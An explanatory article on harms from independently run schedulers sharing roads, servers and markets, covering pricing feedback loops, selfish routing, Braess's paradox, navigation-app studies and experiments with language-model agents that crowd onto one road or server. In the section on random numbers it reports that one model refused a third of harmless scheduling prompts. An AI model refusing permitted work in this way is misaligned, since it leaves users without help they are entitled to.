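# Hazards from independently run AI schedulers that share infrastructure

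## What an interaction hazard is

Software increasingly decides when a delivery van leaves its depot, when an electric car starts to charge and which server handles a request. Many organisations run such programs, and the programs rely on the same roads, cables and suppliers. Even when each program does what its owner wants, together they can produce a queue, a collision, a blackout or a shortage. An interaction hazard is the possibility of harm arising in this way. It does not require artificial intelligence, since the two programs in one of the best-known cases did little more than multiply.

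In 2011 a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley, went to Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book that had gone out of print. Fifteen used copies started at $35.54. The cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), describes how he kept reloading the page and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

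0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

a rise of nearly 27 per cent a day. On the second day bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57, and eight more cycles took it to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. From there the same two rules would have needed about 51 days to get back to the peak.

*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives a different undercutting factor, 0.9963, which makes the daily rise 26.6 per cent. Eisen's prices rule out 0.9963. Starting from bordeebook's first price of about $2,198,000, two cycles give $3,537,000 with 0.9983 but only $3,523,000 with 0.9963. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which uses the story as teaching material, both give 99.83 per cent.

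Eisen guessed that profnath wanted the lowest price by a small margin. He suspected that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy the other copy if an order came in, which would explain its markup. Two separate businesses each ran a fixed pricing rule, and either rule would settle after one step against a rival with a constant price. Together they drove prices up because the product of their two factors was above 1, which neither seller could work out from its own settings alone. If profnath had undercut by 22 per cent instead of 0.17 per cent, the product would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen towards zero.

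The damage was slight, partly because the loop ran only once a day and someone eventually noticed. Chiodo and Müller calculate that at ten cycles a second, the price of a $20 book would pass $2 million in under five seconds.

### The terms

A *scheduler* is software that decides when, where or in what order to use a resource. The booksellers' programs chose prices rather than times, so they fit this definition only loosely, but the same mechanism applies to schedulers. An *operator* is the company, agency or person that runs a scheduler and sets its goal. *Shared infrastructure* means the roads, orbits, grids, networks, services or suppliers that several operators use and none fully controls. Its *capacity* is the most demand it can serve in a given time, and demand above that is *overload*.

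Suppose a warehouse dock can unload six lorries an hour, and two haulage firms, unaware of each other, each schedule four lorries for eight o'clock. Each plan is well within the dock's capacity, so it passes any check the firm might run on it. But together the firms send eight lorries, so two have to wait.

What the firms do next depends on whether they would rather queue or come an hour later. If both would rather come later, then one firm arriving at eight and the other at nine is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices, good or bad, from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The reverse arrangement is an equilibrium too, and nothing in either scheduler determines which of the two occurs. If both would rather queue, both keep arriving at eight and queuing, which is also an equilibrium.

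Schedulers become coupled in three ways. They may draw on the same capacity, as at the dock. They may change the same setting, as when one program opens a valve that another has just closed. Or they may react to the same signal, such as a price, a forecast or an alarm. Reacting to the same signal tends to produce *correlated choices*, which match more often than independent choices would. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes this in financial markets, where trading programs with similar strategies and nearly the same data can all try to sell at once.

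A signal can also come from the schedulers themselves. Each bookseller's program read the price the other had just set, which created a feedback loop. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, expect feedback to be stable where reinforcing and inhibiting influences are both present, and unstable where only one kind is. The booksellers' case suggests that the relative size of the influences matters too. Their loop had both kinds, but prices ran away because the 27 per cent increase outweighed the 0.17 per cent decrease. Timing also matters. The *delay* in a loop is the time between a change in the shared system and a scheduler's response to it.

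Darius and colleagues also separate direct interaction, in which one program observes or messages another, from indirect interaction through changes in the environment. The hauliers at the dock interact indirectly, because each responds to a queue without needing to know whose lorries are in it.

An *interaction hazard* is possible harm from systems acting together even though each meets its own specification. The term is narrower than "emergent behaviour", which Darius and colleagues define as behaviour of the whole that nobody could deduce from the individual components, and which in everyday use suggests surprise. An interaction hazard can be predictable, as the booksellers' spiral would have been to anyone who saw both rules together. It also need not be a disaster, whereas "systemic risk" usually implies one. *Institutional AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, arguing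 that a group of them can become unstable even if each model remains aligned, meaning that it keeps to what its designers intend.

A price ceiling can limit the harm from an interaction hazard without removing the interaction. Eisen remarked that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. If bordeebook had set a ceiling of $500, the climb would have stopped there, with both sellers asking about fourteen times the price of a used copy. The objection that every interaction hazard is just a bad specification still has some force, because the more a specification covers other people's systems, the fewer hazards fall outside it. But operators can rarely write such a specification, since they seldom know what else is running.

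### What falls outside

An investigator can usually tell an interaction hazard from other hazards by checking whether every system met its specification and whether the harm would have happened with the other systems switched off.

A *component fault* is not an interaction hazard, because a component fails to meet its specification. On 1 August 2012 a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital forgot to copy new code to a server. The firm's software stopped recording completed orders as complete and kept placing them again, which cost about $460 million in 45 minutes. Chiodo and Müller classify this as a collision, arguing that several algorithms inside the firm combined badly. By the definition here it was a component fault, because a server was running the wrong code and would have repeated its orders whatever software other traders used.

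A *common cause* is one outside event that makes several systems fail or react at once. A storm that cuts the power to two depots stops both fleets, and it would have stopped either fleet even if the other did not exist. Common causes are harder to separate from interaction hazards when the systems keep working. If the storm closes a motorway and both fleets correctly divert to the same small bridge, the storm explains why they diverted together, but the bridge jams only because there are two fleets. The jam is an interaction hazard triggered by a common cause.

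In an attack, somebody means to do harm or to profit by deceit, but an attack can also set off interactions. Chiodo and Müller trace the crash of the US stock market on 6 May 2010 partly to a trader who placed large orders that he intended to cancel. Automated trading programs at many firms then reacted to the false signal and to each other, and the main indices lost about 9 per cent and recovered nearly all of it within 36 minutes. The size of the programs' role is less clear. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found high-frequency trading contributed to the crash without causing it. An attacker can also fake the independence of separate operators. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "Sybil" attack, in which a single party poses as many unrelated agents to evade competition rules.

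The definition also excludes deliberate collusion, because there the parties want the joint result. Unintended collusion still qualifies, whatever its status in competition law. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues in which margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations and by 9 per cent across markets with any competition. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted towards collusion. If so, drivers could have paid more without any manager agreeing to it, because each program optimised for profit as specified.

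### One owner with many programs, many owners with one program

An interaction hazard can also arise within a single company, for example when its routing, charging and maintenance programs, written by separate teams, get in each other's way. The mechanism is the same as when the programs have different owners, because each program meets its specification and the harm needs more than one of them. Hammond and colleagues think agents with a common goal are most likely to have a single owner, since a company may split a task among several agents to keep each part manageable or to have a spare if one fails. *EAIR* (2026) is about constraints that do not survive handoffs, approvals and delegation between language-model agents in one enterprise. The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, which arose among the company's own automated programs, is another example.

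These are interaction hazards, but the infrastructure is not shared in the sense above. One owner can run all its programs together in a test environment, read all the logs and order any team to change its code, while two rival hauliers can do none of this with each other's systems. We can therefore learn a good deal about mechanisms from single-owner systems, but much less about how hard the problem is to fix when nobody is in charge.

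The opposite case is a supplier that sells one scheduling product to hundreds of operators, who then in a sense share one decision-maker. If a bug crashes every copy at midnight, the hazard is a widespread component fault, because each copy would have crashed even if it were running alone. If every copy correctly finds that two in the morning is the cheapest hour, and their combined demand exceeds capacity, that is an interaction hazard, and counting owners overstates how varied the choices are. Hammond and colleagues expect this to become more common as many products are built on a few large AI models and share their biases and weaknesses. They also note a possible benefit, that systems built on the same model may be able to predict one another more easily. At the dock, prediction would help only if two identical schedulers also had a way to determine which of them should come later.

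### Two existing classifications

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is wanted. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents with identical preferences over outcomes. *Conflict* occurs among agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. It is any outcome off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation, such as between competitors in a market.

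They illustrate miscoordination with a small experiment on language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the actions. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. A vision model described road scenes to both. Although both agents had the goal of letting the ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the fine-tuning. The models are old and the set-up is artificial, but the failure resembles the dock problem because each convention works when everyone follows it and the two conflict when combined.

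This scheme helps schedulers by pointing to remedies. Agents with the same preferences can solve their problem by talking, because one can announce its plan, the rest can fit in, and nobody has a reason to lie. Rival hauliers do have a reason to lie, since a firm might deter others by announcing that it will use the dock at eight o'clock, then send only half the lorries. The two-firm dock is therefore a case of conflict in this technical sense, even though both firms would gain from taking turns and neither is hostile.

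The three categories fit some other cases less well. Hammond and colleagues mention the booksellers in a footnote to their discussion of collusion, yet the sellers did not cooperate and neither gained. The case fits better under feedback loops, where they return to it. A larger gap concerns people who run no scheduler. If two fleets both cut through a village to save five minutes, and no other arrangement would help either fleet without hurting the other, the outcome lies on the frontier. It therefore involves no conflict, miscoordination or collusion, even though the villagers have to put up with the lorries. Blackouts are similar, since most of the people who lose power had no say in any program. Hammond and colleagues partly make up for this gap with a separate list of seven risk factors, of which "network effects" and "destabilising dynamics" bear most directly on schedulers. These factors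 describe mechanisms, and apply whatever the agents' goals are.

Chiodo and Müller define an *algorithmic collision* by ignorance rather than by goals. It happens when algorithms interact without awareness of each other, or when the people deploying them do not know what else is operating in the same environment. The definition explicitly includes very simple rules, so it fits the booksellers and most schedulers now in service. Testing one product at a time misses these collisions because they depend on what else is running.

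But an interaction hazard does not require ignorance. Two hauliers may know all about each other and still keep arriving at eight, because neither gains by changing its arrival time alone. The concept is also very broad, which the paper partly acknowledges by calling itself an early concept paper. It covers Knight Capital's missing code, AI models that deteriorate when developers train them on other models' output, and a dinner guest who feels obliged to clear a plate that the host feels obliged to refill.

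Chiodo and Müller measure the problem by counting possible pairs of systems. N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the possible interactions, and they use this to argue for registering, licensing and monitoring algorithms. The count can far overstate the danger because most pairs share nothing and cannot harm each other, and Chiodo and Müller concede that not all interactions add to the risk in the same way. It can also understate the danger, because some hazards arise only when more than two systems interact. If three hauliers each send three lorries to the dock in the same hour, nine arrive but the dock can unload only six. Checking each pair of hauliers would not reveal the problem, because any two send only six lorries between them.

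## Individually efficient choices that slow a shared network

A lorry that joins the queue at a full dock has to wait, and it also lengthens the wait for every lorry behind it. Its haulier has a reason to avoid the first delay but much less reason to avoid the second, which falls partly on other firms. Economists call a cost that one party's choice imposes on others an *externality*. If x vehicles use a road and each takes a time ℓ(x), one more vehicle adds roughly

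ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

to the total, where ℓ′(x) is the amount by which one extra vehicle slows each of the others. The first term is the newcomer's own journey time. The second is the delay it causes to the x vehicles already there, and software that looks for the quickest route ignores it.

In 1973 the game theorist Robert Rosenthal described what are now called *congestion games*. Each player picks a set of resources, such as servers, charging points or the roads that make up a route. The cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum over the resources it picked. Rosenthal proved that such a game always has an equilibrium in which every player keeps to one choice. In the proof, each resource has a score equal to its cost with one user, plus its cost with two users, and so on up to the current number of users. When a single player switches, the total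 of these scores changes by exactly as much as that player's own cost. Every switch that helps the player therefore lowers the total, and because there are finitely many arrangements, the switching has to stop.

The players may settle into an inefficient equilibrium. The *price of anarchy* is the total cost at equilibrium (at the worst one, if there are several) divided by the lowest total cost that any assignment of players to resources could achieve. A value of 1 means that the equilibrium achieves this lowest cost.

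### Pigou's two roads

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou used a pair of roads to show how individually efficient choices can slow a shared network. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes and the other takes 60 minutes times the share of traffic using it. The second road is never slower than the first, so at equilibrium everyone takes it and needs 60 minutes. If the drivers split evenly, half would need 60 minutes and half would need 30, for an average of 45, the lowest possible. The ratio of the equilibrium average to the lowest possible average, called the price of anarchy, is 60/45, or 4/3. The even split does not last if drivers choose for themselves, because anyone on the slow road can save nearly half an hour by switching.

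The result depends on how many parties make the decisions. A single operator running all the vehicles would count every delay and choose the even split. Two equal fleets, each minimising its own total travel time, would each send two-thirds of their vehicles down the variable road, and the average would be 46.7 minutes. With ten equal fleets, it would be 55 minutes. Larger fleets keep the average lower because much of the delay each one causes falls on its own vehicles. A navigation company with the same share of traffic does not lower the average in this way if it gives each customer the quickest route.

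### How large the loss can be

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that when users choose their own fastest routes, the worst possible ratio of total delay to the minimum achievable is 4/3 for a network of any size or shape, if delay on each road is linear (a fixed time plus an amount proportional to traffic). They also assumed that each user is a negligible part of the traffic and can compare delays exactly, that the amount of traffic is fixed, and that the system is at equilibrium.

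Pigou's roads illustrate the proof. It first routes half the drivers in the same proportions as at equilibrium, which here puts them all on the variable road. They take 30 minutes each, contributing 15 minutes to the average over all drivers. With linear delays, this is always the best way to route half the traffic, and the total travel time is always at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. The proof then adds the other half of the drivers. Whichever road they take, each adds at least 60 minutes to the total, counting both their own time and the delay they cause. This adds at least 30 minutes to the average, so no assignment can bring the average below 45 minutes, three-quarters of the equilibrium time.

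The assumption of linear delays matters a great deal because real roads tend to slow gradually at first and then sharply as they fill. If the variable road takes 60 times the fourth power of its share, everyone still needs 60 minutes at equilibrium. But the best assignment puts about 67 per cent of drivers on that road, where they need only 12 minutes, and brings the average down to 27.9. The ratio is now 2.15, and it grows without limit as the power increases. For steep delays, Roughgarden and Tardos guarantee only that the total travel time at equilibrium is never more than the best achievable total for twice as much traffic.

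The size of each user's load also matters. A user who has to send an indivisible load along one route is more like a haulier with one large convoy than a commuter. With such users, the worst ratio for linear delays rises to 2.5 when the loads are equal. Roughgarden and Tardos show that when delay shoots up near capacity, even two such users can reach an equilibrium arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

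These are worst cases, and a real network may be far from them. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) varies the traffic in a standard model of Sioux Falls. The price of anarchy is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, then rises above 1 and falls back towards it in very heavy traffic. A ratio near 1 in heavy traffic means only that the best possible routing would be almost as slow. The paper also constructs a three-link network that doesn't follow this pattern, where the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

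### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road can slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 cars travel from Start to End, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on that road. The roads from A to End and from Start to B always take 45 minutes. The cars split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

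Now someone opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it gets through in about 40 minutes, and others follow. Going to A never takes more than 40 minutes, even if all 4,000 cars do it, so it is always faster than the 45-minute road to B. Likewise, crossing from A to B and driving on to End is always faster than taking the 45-minute road from A to End. So everyone drives Start–A–B–End, and every trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. As HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* points out, a driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes.

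If only 500 cars used the link and the rest split evenly, the average would be 64.7 minutes, slightly better than before. But those 500 would need 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would need 67.5, and a quickest-route rule wouldn't keep the others off the link. When every car follows that rule, closing the link would save everyone 15 minutes.

The paradox also shows why we cannot use the price of anarchy to judge whether navigation software makes traffic worse. The ratio compares equilibrium with the best possible routing, but the practical alternative to an app is drivers who know less. If no driver had heard of the link, every trip would take 65 minutes, and an app that revealed it would add 15 minutes. Where most drivers know only one of two equally good roads, an app would help by spreading them across both. Finding out which effect is larger in a given city requires measurement.

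### Evidence on navigation apps

Navigation apps belong to separate companies. They may use learned models to forecast delays, but the relevant step here is a simple rule to offer each driver a quick route. The National notes that each provider gets data only from its own users' devices. The companies do not publish their algorithms, and drivers can ignore the advice.

Residents complained about traffic apps early on. *Why traffic apps make congestion worse* (Sanders, 2018) describes apps directing cars off freeways onto city streets that were not built for them. Cities responded by closing streets to non-residents at commuting hours, and residents put up fake detour signs. Such reports show where cars went, but a street can also fill up because a city has more cars, and comparing traffic counts from before and after an app becomes popular cannot separate the two causes.

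Simulations avoid this problem by running the same trips with and without guidance. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated a December day in Salt Lake City, with 82,500 to 137,000 trips an hour. They picked vehicles at random, in proportion to Google Maps' actual use, and gave each the quickest route according to traffic data refreshed every ten minutes. These vehicles saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their carbon dioxide emissions. Those that changed route saved 12.5 and 3.4 per cent respectively.

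This is a real benefit for the guided drivers, but the savings are averages over guided vehicles only, so they do not show whether other drivers gained or lost. The day fell during the pandemic, when traffic was light. The researchers, nearly all from Google, expected savings to grow as congestion returned. The simulation's typical error in trip times was 17 per cent off-peak and 25 per cent at the peak, which is large compared with a saving of 6.5 per cent, although comparing two runs of the same model should cancel some of that error.

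In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, with 0 to 100 per cent of drivers following routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox or TomTom. They counted emissions from all vehicles. In light traffic, guidance usually cut emissions. In heavy traffic, it cut them when few drivers used it, but the benefit often shrank or disappeared as more did. The reversals were clearest in Rome, where emissions were lowest with 20 per cent of drivers following Bing Maps, or 40 per cent following Google Maps. At high adoption, emissions there rose above the level with no guidance, by 9.1 per cent for Bing Maps and 2.2 per cent for Google Maps.

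In Milan, by contrast, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when every driver was guided. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest this is because the apps moved Milan's traffic onto major roads that had been fairly empty, while in Rome they sent more cars to roads that were already busy. At full adoption, the number of road segments in use fell by 4 to 7 per cent in Milan and by 10 to 14 per cent in Florence and Rome. A route that saves fuel for one car can still waste it when thousands of cars take it, and TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account, followed much the same pattern as the other services.

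These simulations may overstate the crowding. Cornacchia and colleagues asked the services for routes on future dates, so the answers reflected typical traffic rather than the jam that the guided cars were creating. A live app could send later drivers elsewhere. The simulation also assumes that unguided drivers follow a slightly randomised version of the quickest route it computes. The study is good evidence that more guidance is not always better, but the exact share of guided cars at which the benefit fades is much less certain.

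*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month field experiment in which Google changed its routing in ten large US cities. In each city, the team chose about 100 congested road segments. On alternate days, Google Maps steered drivers away from them if another route took a similar time. Because treated and untreated days alternated throughout, growth in traffic affected both almost equally and could not explain a difference between them.

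The change altered under 2 per cent of observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the chosen segments and by about 0.35 per cent across all affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars. The second estimate is less precise but more important, because it accounts for any slowdown the diverted cars caused. Both figures compare two versions of Google Maps, so they do not show what would happen without the app. They do suggest that ordinary routing could be improved by rerouting a small share of trips.

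Pigou's roads show why such a small change can work. If an app moved 10 per cent of drivers from the variable road to the slow one, their trip would still take 60 minutes, while everyone else's would fall to 54. The drivers who moved would gain nothing, and any one of them could save almost six minutes by ignoring the advice. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) describes a method that learns from data how drivers respond to different kinds of recommendation, then chooses advice that allows for refusals. Full compliance may not be necessary, since *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) found that central routing could save significant time even when it gave only moderate weight to the common good.

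In its trial, Google added a penalty to busy roads when routing its own users. The penalty was a crude version of the missing term x · ℓ′(x), which road pricing is meant to add through charges. If every driver's route choice accounted for the full term, the equilibrium would be the best possible routing, at least for the usual delay functions. But a rival app that still sought the quickest route would send its users onto the roads Google had cleared, undoing some of the gain.

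### Whether the bound applies in practice

The 4/3 theorem covers only systems at equilibrium, so independent schedulers can cause delays beyond its bound even where delays are linear. Suppose two identical roads each take 60 minutes times their share of traffic. An even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, at 30 minutes a trip, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1, meaning that independent choices add no delay at equilibrium. But if every driver's software picks whichever road was quicker yesterday, any slight imbalance sends all the traffic to one road the next day and to the other the day after. Every trip then takes 60 minutes, 30 more than at equilibrium.

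Rosenthal's argument does not rule this out, because it assumes players switch one at a time, using up-to-date information. When many switch at once, or act on old data, the score can rise. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) describes separate lines of research on how much efficiency a network loses at equilibrium as more drivers use apps, and on whether traffic reaches an equilibrium at all. Learning systems that keep adjusting to each other may never reach one.

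Commuter traffic probably comes closest to meeting the condition. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, think real city traffic is likely to be nearer to the drivers' equilibrium than to the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos likewise expect a steady state mainly among daily commuters and long-running computer applications, where the same choice recurs. A delivery fleet whose orders change every hour is much less likely to settle into a steady state, so the bound is weaker evidence about its effect on the roads.

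## Schedulers with the same information making the same choice

Two identical roads can jam in turn when every driver's software applies the same rule to yesterday's travel times. Half the drivers should take each road, but a rule that treats everyone alike gives no basis for deciding which drivers take which road. The economist Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994 with a story about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe.

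A hundred people decide separately each Thursday whether to go to a bar. The evening is worth the trip if fewer than 60 come. Everyone knows how many came in past weeks, and each person goes if they expect that. Suppose they all use the same forecasting method. If it predicts 40, all 100 go, and if it predicts 80, nobody does, so the forecast is wrong in both cases because everyone acts on it.

Arthur then simulated people who used different methods. Each had a few simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance soon averaged about 60 out of 100 without anyone being assigned to go or stay at home, though it kept fluctuating.

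Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced the problem in 1997 to the *minority game*. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Players see only which side won in the last m rounds. Each has a few tables that give a choice for every possible recent history, and follows the table that would have done best so far. With m = 2, there are four possible histories and only 16 different tables. If 101 players have two tables each, there are about 13 copies of every table, and players using the same table change sides together. In simulations with memories this short, the numbers on each side swing more than they would if everyone flipped a coin, but with somewhat longer memories they swing less.

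### From correlation to overload

We can calculate how much matching choices add to the swings. Suppose each of N schedulers uses a resource with probability p. Count a scheduler as 1 if it uses the resource and 0 if it does not. That number has variance p(1 − p). If any two schedulers' choices have correlation r, their covariance is r · p(1 − p). The variance of total demand is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice:

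Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) · r · p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

If 100 schedulers each have an even chance of using a resource with capacity 60, average demand is 50 whatever the correlation between their choices. If the choices are independent, the variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5, so capacity is two standard deviations above the average. The chance of overload is then about 2 per cent under the normal approximation. With r = 0.05, the variance is 5.95 times as large and the standard deviation rises to 12.2. Capacity is then 0.82 standard deviations above the average, and the chance of overload is about 20 per cent.

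An operator comparing two of these schedulers would hardly notice the correlation, because the two would make the same choice 52.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. Adding more schedulers does not remove the correlation's effect. With 10,000 schedulers and a capacity of 6,000, independent choices would almost never cause an overload, but with r = 0.05 the chance of one would be about 19 per cent.

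A correlation of this size can come from a shared signal that typically moves every scheduler's probability up or down by about 11 percentage points. The 20 per cent figure assumes that demand follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for such a signal but not for every source of correlation. Suppose instead that all the schedulers follow the same coin flip on one day in twenty and choose independently on the other days. The correlation is still 0.05 and the variance is the same, but the chance of overload is only about 4 per cent. Most of those overloads, however, involve all 100 schedulers.

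### A warning that filled one road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 language-model agents a choice between two identical roads. A road carrying n of N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so every trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, without extended reasoning. The researchers ran all the agents, but each planned only its own commute, as it might for a separate user. Each prompt contained the rules, the agent's own road and travel time on the past five days, a traffic broadcast, and a request to consider how other drivers might react.

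Only the broadcast varied. With no broadcast, almost every agent changed roads every day, and trips averaged 96 minutes. Reporting the previous day's travel times cut the average to 71 minutes. A one-line tip naming the less crowded road cut it to 64, not far above the 60.8 minutes expected if each agent chose its road by coin flip. The average rose to 95 minutes when the tip also warned that many drivers would probably see it and switch, so the road might become congested.

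About 96 per cent of the agents now used the same road. When 47 drivers share one road and three the other, a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes, but could cut that to 26.4 by switching if no one else switched. Most agents stayed on the crowded road anyway, and they often mentioned other drivers switching when they explained why. All ten populations were still stuck after 100 rounds. The 4/3 bound did not apply because the agents never reached equilibrium, and their average travel time was 1.58 times the best possible.

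If f is the share of drivers who take the road that was less crowded the day before, the average trip over many rounds takes

60 + 160[(average f − ½)² + variance of f] minutes.

The agents can lose time by consistently favouring one choice or by swinging between choices from day to day. Under the bare tip, f averaged 0.54 and the swings caused more delay than the consistent preference. Under the warning, f averaged 0.04 and the consistent preference accounted for nearly all the delay. Correlation alone would be a poor guide to the delay under the warning because, given the message, the agents could have been choosing independently, each with the same very low chance of taking the empty road.

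The warning also made results worse for other models, but by varying amounts. It raised the average by about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and 5 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither locked onto one road. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 minutes with low reasoning and 75 with medium, compared with 91.5 without reasoning in the matching runs. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, got stuck even at its default reasoning level and with only the bare tip, averaging 92 minutes.

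Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 240 people in twelve groups of 20. Half the groups received the travel times, and half received the tip with the warning. Trips averaged about 62 minutes under either message, which is the average expected if everyone in groups of that size had chosen by coin flip. The people differed from one another much more than the agents did. Some habitually followed the reports and others went against them, which may have kept the roads balanced. The comparison with the agents is loose, since the people earned a bonus for fast trips and played at a different time.

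Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups under the tip and warning. With five agents and 15 people, both averaged about 61 minutes. With ten of each, people averaged 57 minutes and agents 66.5. With 15 agents and five people, people averaged 43.5 minutes and agents 80.2, because people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The whole group then averaged 71 minutes, close to the 70 that is the best possible when all 15 agents take the same road. A user who delegated the choice to an agent would have fared much worse than one who chose the road themselves.

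### Nine jobs and two servers

The road agents were worrying about each other, but Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* that agents could also crowd together when they had only correct information about the resource. Their agents sent jobs to two simulated servers. Server A had failed and recovered, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. In the final round, nine agents had one job each. A could process six jobs and B two, and any job rejected in that round missed its deadline. All nine agents saw a record showing that A had just processed a request. They could not see each other's choices, and each had instructions to finish only its own job.

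If all nine agents choose A, A completes six jobs and rejects three, while B is idle. Sending six or seven jobs to A and the rest to B would complete eight. Each agent has a two-thirds chance of success at A but would be certain to succeed if it alone moved to B, so all nine choosing A is not an equilibrium.

With identical prompts, though, no agent has a reason to be the one that moves. The most that a shared decision rule can do is give each agent the same probability p of choosing A. If the agents then choose independently, the number of completed jobs averages

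Σ (9 choose m) · pᵐ(1 − p)⁹⁻ᵐ · [min(m, 6) + min(9 − m, 2)],

summed over m, the number choosing A, from 0 to 9. The best value is p ≈ 0.74, which gives 7.40 jobs. A then receives six or seven requests in about 54 per cent of rounds, and all eight jobs finish. In the other rounds chance sends too many or too few, and some capacity goes unused.

Self-interest only slightly reduces the number of jobs completed here. Agents who knew the capacities and the number of rivals, and cared only about their own jobs, would reach an equilibrium in which each chose A with probability 0.81. They would complete 7.29 jobs on average, 0.11 fewer than the best independent result. If they all chose A, they would complete 1.40 fewer than that best result.

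Four of the five models tested sent almost all their requests to A, the larger server. These four, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, completed an average of 6.00 to 6.04 jobs, even though Sol and Opus ran with medium reasoning. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two-thirds of its requests to the smaller server and completed an average of 4.88 jobs. In a separate test, telling agents that nine of them were competing had no effect on Haiku and no consistent effect on Luna.

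### Giving each agent a different number

If identical agents with identical prompts crowd together, giving each one something different to act on might separate them. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same set of complete prompts, so only the way the researchers grouped them differed. These are the average numbers of jobs completed:

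| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol sent 160 of its 216 requests to A when the group's numbers matched and 158 when they differed. Its average choice barely changed, so the improvement came from agents in the same group no longer basing their choices on the same number. In an earlier test, Sol had always chosen A when its number was below 0.7 and usually chosen B when it was higher. A shared high number could therefore send most of a group to B, which had room for two, and this is why groups with a shared number did worse than groups with no number.

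Haiku kept choosing A regardless of its number. Instructing it to choose B if its number was below 0.22, and otherwise to decide for itself, raised its average from 6.00 to 7.33. The same instruction lowered Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the agents left free to decide also chose B. Opus was not in the grouping test. In the five-model comparison, it had refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

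Agents may also base their choices on a number that nobody intended them to use. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents had to decide whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one-third participating. The loss was the squared gap between the actual share and the target. If each agent takes part with probability one-third, the variance formula gives an average loss of 0.056 when the four choose independently and 0.222 when they always make the same choice. Each prompt included a long identifier, which the agents had not been asked to use. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of its range.

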